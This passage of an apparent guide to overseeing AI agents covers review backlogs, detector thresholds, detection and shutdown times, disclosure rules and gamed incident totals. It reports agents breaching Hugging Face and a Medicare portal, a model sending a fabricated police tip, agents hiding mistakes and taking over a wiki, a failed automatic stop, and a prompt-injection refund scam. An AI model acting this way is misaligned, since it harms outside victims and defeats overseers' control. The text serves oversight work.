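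| Tools under suspension, and any check set to fail open | Changes to models, policies and detectors |
| Length of the review queue and age of its oldest flag | Dispositions, and the number of flags still without one |

A figure can be useless in the wrong column. If agents break a rule twice a day, its hourly violation rate is almost always zero, and showing that rate on a live view would only falsely reassure people. Coverage can instead mislead in a weekly summary. A check that was down for seven hours still has 96% coverage for the week, which looks acceptable unless the summary also gives the length of the gap.

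### One reviewer and 29 flags

The detector for misleading messages raises 29 flags a day. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read a conversation, compare it with the trace and write down a decision, a day's flags take nine hours and 40 minutes to review. One person can handle 24 in an eight-hour day. The backlog therefore grows by five a day and reaches 100 after 20 working days, when a new flag waits more than four days for review.

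That estimate is favourable because it assumes that the reviewer spends the whole working day on flags and that there are no sessions at weekends. With six hours of reviewing a day, one person handles 18 flags and the backlog grows by 11 a day. If Saturday and Sunday each bring 8,000 sessions, about 24 more flags are waiting on Monday morning, which is a full day's work before Monday's flags arrive.

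Matching review capacity to the average number of flags isn't enough either. Suppose better software cuts the review time to sixteen and a half minutes, so that one person can just manage 29 flags a day. Even if flags arrive independently at a steady rate, about 15% of days will bring 35 or more. The surplus from those days stays in the queue because the reviewer can't use earlier quiet days to work ahead.

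With a second reviewer, capacity rises to 48 flags a day, so the 29 daily flags take up 60% of it. The reviewers can use the remaining time to read a random sample of unflagged sessions. At five minutes each, 300 sessions take 25 hours, or about four days of the two reviewers' spare time.

The easiest remedy is to make the detector less sensitive, but this can also do the most damage. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the daily flags from 29 to 20 and the confirmed violations from nine to seven. The queue clears and the dashboard shows 22% fewer confirmed violations, but two more misleading conversations a day go unnoticed. If the retailer raises the threshold, it should mark the change on its charts and use the new sensitivity to estimate the true rate.

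Reading the most serious flags first does no harm if the reviewer eventually reads them all, but when the backlog keeps growing, the reviewer never reaches the least serious ones. If the team has underrated a type of violation, those flags can go unread and the team won't notice its mistake. Of the 24 flags read each day, the reviewer could pick four at random from the lower-ranked ones.

A backlog of unreviewed flags also lowers the published count. Nine of the 29 flags are correct, so a reviewer who reads a random 24 of them will probably confirm only seven or eight, and the count will fall even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. The weekly summary should therefore show the number of unreviewed flags next to the number of confirmed violations.

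Tired reviewers also make the count unreliable. The retailer can have a second person judge one flag in ten without seeing the first decision. If the two reviewers often disagree, the policy may be vague, or one of them may be hurrying.

### Time to detect, acknowledge and contain

Three intervals describe how quickly a team responds. Time to detect runs from the start of the violation to the first alert. Time to acknowledge runs from that alert until a person takes responsibility for it, so an automatic reply doesn't count. Time to contain runs from the alert until the agent can do no more harm of that kind, which is usually well before anyone has found the cause or repaired the damage. In the gift case, these were 18, 7 and 21 minutes.

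Time to detect can be measured only for violations that somebody detects, so a better detector that uncovers an old violation raises the average even though monitoring has improved. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, describes a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic says the tip went undetected for 72 days. One such case among 99 that were each detected in 15 minutes raises the average to over 17 hours, while the median stays at 15 minutes. The retailer should report the median and the longest time, and record when each violation began and when somebody found it.

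OpenAI has published self-measured response times for two incidents. The first is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The dates here come from OpenAI's report, as cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July, about a week after the attack, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

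The time to detect is eleven days measured from 8 July and six measured from 13 July. A company that publishes only the interval can choose either figure, so it has to publish the starting event as well. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test. An early alert also helps only if someone opens it in time, and a replay of one incident doesn't show how many false alarms would have competed for the responders' attention that week.

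A live case on 20 September 2026 gives better evidence. OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model in training within 15 minutes of it reaching the internet without permission, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* adds that the automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers halted it by hand. If OpenAI had given only the first two times, the incident would have seemed to be successfully handled in 18 minutes. The retailer's agents receive about 150 refund requests in 18 minutes and 1,250 in two and a half hours.

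A team therefore has to test its shutdown mechanism as well as its alarms. The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for agent incidents on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for shutdown policies that also cover monitor failures and tampering with the monitor. Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. The retailer could suspend refunds for one minute each month at a quiet hour and time how long the stop order takes to reach every process.

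Even when the stop control works, people may be too slow to use it. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In a few clear cases, the retailer can let software act before a person does. A rule that suspends gift refunds after three completed payments to the wrong card would have taken effect at 11:20 and prevented the last three misdirected payments. A false alarm would have delayed some refunds until the engineer checked.

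### Reports to people outside

The retailer first needs to tell the eight customers whose money went elsewhere, since they may be waiting for it. The payment company may be able to recover some of the payments. If an agent revealed personal data, privacy law may also require a report to a regulator. Developers of the most capable models must also decide what to tell the public about misbehaviour that may have harmed nobody.

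OpenAI set out its answer in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six reports on individual cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a possible case. The company's safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside, and they decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

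| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require notice to third parties | None |

OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes*. It now intends to publish even when it can't fully explain a behaviour or hasn't finished the measures to prevent a repeat. This is an improvement for small cases, one of which dated from October 2025 and took about eleven months to reach the public.

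Serious cases gain much less, because the track for large investigations has no deadline. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). An early account of such a case may be wrong or may expose a victim that hasn't yet secured its systems, but a company can set a deadline for a short first notice without setting one for the full report. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia's government services agency that OpenAI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware, and the agency could do little to protect itself before it knew of the breach.

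OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. It calls the six an initial set, not a full account of the cases it knows about. The warning is correct. The six cases have no denominator and no known selection rule, so a next batch of twelve would not show that the models had become twice as bad.

Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources. It covers failed and successful attempts, in both internal tests and real use, and includes some tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. The only common criterion is that outside evaluators would consider the model's actions problematic. According to Mills, most of the incidents so far were not known to have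 caused harm outside the tests.

Her sources also said that the companies carry out at least hundreds of thousands of test runs. If there were 30,000 incidents in 300,000 runs, the rate would be 10%, and in three million runs it would be 1%. Neither rate would describe ordinary use, because the runs are all tests, while the incidents include some from real use. The incident figure does show that investigators have a very large number of cases to sort.

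Other published totals differ mainly because their authors counted different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6 | Cases that OpenAI selected for its first reports |
| About 30 | Unauthorised actions in training or tests that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar |
| 44 | Documented incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in METR's catalogue |
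| Over 80 | The TechRadar author's own tally from developers' reports and documented cases |
| Tens of thousands | Anything that Mills's sources regarded as an incident under investigation |

The agencies' October practices offer definitions that could narrow these differences. They call the central event an "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies must now use for AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these incidents as significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. The ten practices cover preparation, detection,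 response, recovery and reporting, and they include severity scores, drills and channels for outsiders to report problems.

These definitions count an attacker's instructions as instructions, so if a customer hides text in a message that tricks the refund agent into paying a stranger, the agent has not caused a control incident. That suits a developer who wants to know when models depart from their instructions on their own, but the retailer loses the same $240 either way. The retailer should count both kinds of case and label the cause. "Significant" is also open to interpretation, so two companies could apply the definition in good faith and still publish different totals.

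Under the practices, organisations should meet their legal reporting duties, voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The practices apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but companies that use agents can also follow them.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The duty will apply to few systems before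 December 2027, because the European Union has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article cites the code to qualify OpenAI's claim that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The code does set a standard for serious incidents, but many of the cases in OpenAI's reports, such as a model that hides a mistake in a test, would fall below its threshold.

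All these EU time limits start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so slow detection never makes a report late. If a five-day limit had applied to the July intrusion, it would have started around 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. A company that takes three months to notice an incident can still claim to have met every deadline, so an oversight team should publish the time to detect next to the time to report.

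### Do published totals reward under-counting?

Any organisation that publishes a violation total can reduce it without changing its agents. It can define violations narrowly, switch off a detector, leave flags unreviewed or describe fifty violations as one incident. If customers and journalists compare totals, the company that searched hardest appears to have the worst agents. By this argument, making companies publish totals would discourage them from looking for violations.

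Recent disclosures give the objection some support. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company knew but did not disclose it, and later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. After Reuters published the story, volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). But no total existed at the time for OpenAI to protect. The episode shows that a company can keep a case out of public view by how it classifies it, which would matter just as much if the company did publish totals.

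California's experience with self-driving cars is a closer test. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies that tested such cars with a driver on board to report every year how far the cars drove and how often the automated system disengaged. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the driver had to take control for safety. Many newspapers used these figures to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

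However, the companies had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Apple had been reporting nearly every takeover, but in 2018 it began to report only those it considered important. Its reported rate fell from more than one disengagement per mile to about one in 2,000 miles. Apple explained the change in its report, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have taken the drop for a technical breakthrough. Companies could also improve their figures by testing on easy roads or, worse, by discouraging test drivers from taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. In early 2020 Waymo and Cruise, whose published figures were among the best, said that the measure was a poor guide to safety.

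In April 2025 the department proposed to replace disengagements with more specific events, such as system failures that affect driving, vehicles stuck in the road and hard braking. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has also required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. A company has less room to interpret a crash than a takeover, but the federal reports don't include miles driven, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

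California's example shows that adding a denominator doesn't fix a count when each company can adjust the definition of what it counts. Outsiders could criticise Apple's new definition only because Apple had to file a report, so the example doesn't show that secrecy would have worked better.

Fixed definitions are therefore the first remedy. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The best events to start with are those that leave evidence in other records. The retailer should report completed refunds to the wrong person first, because the payment ledger can confirm them, and list blocked attempts separately.

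Outside auditors can check whether a company applies its definitions honestly if they choose what to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face attack and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, but limited the work to events between 7 and 13 July. They could examine that week in detail but couldn't check whether similar weeks had gone unreported. An auditor of the retailer should draw its own random sample of sessions, including ones that no detector flagged, and compare the log with the payment company's records.

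When operators must publish coverage with every count, they have much less to gain from examining fewer sessions. For example, suppose two retailers run identical agents that each mislead customers in 300 sessions a month. The first examines every session with a detector that catches 90% of violations, and reports 270. The second uses the same detector on a random tenth of its sessions, and reports 27. Judged by totals alone, the second looks ten times better. If both also publish their coverage and sensitivity, a reader can divide 270 by 0.9 and 27 by 0.09 and get 300 each time. The second retailer's estimate is much less certain, with a 95% range from about 200 to 440, so it can't use its small count to claim a low rate. It could still exaggerate its detector's sensitivity or falsely describe its sample as random, so an auditor should check those two claims before the count.
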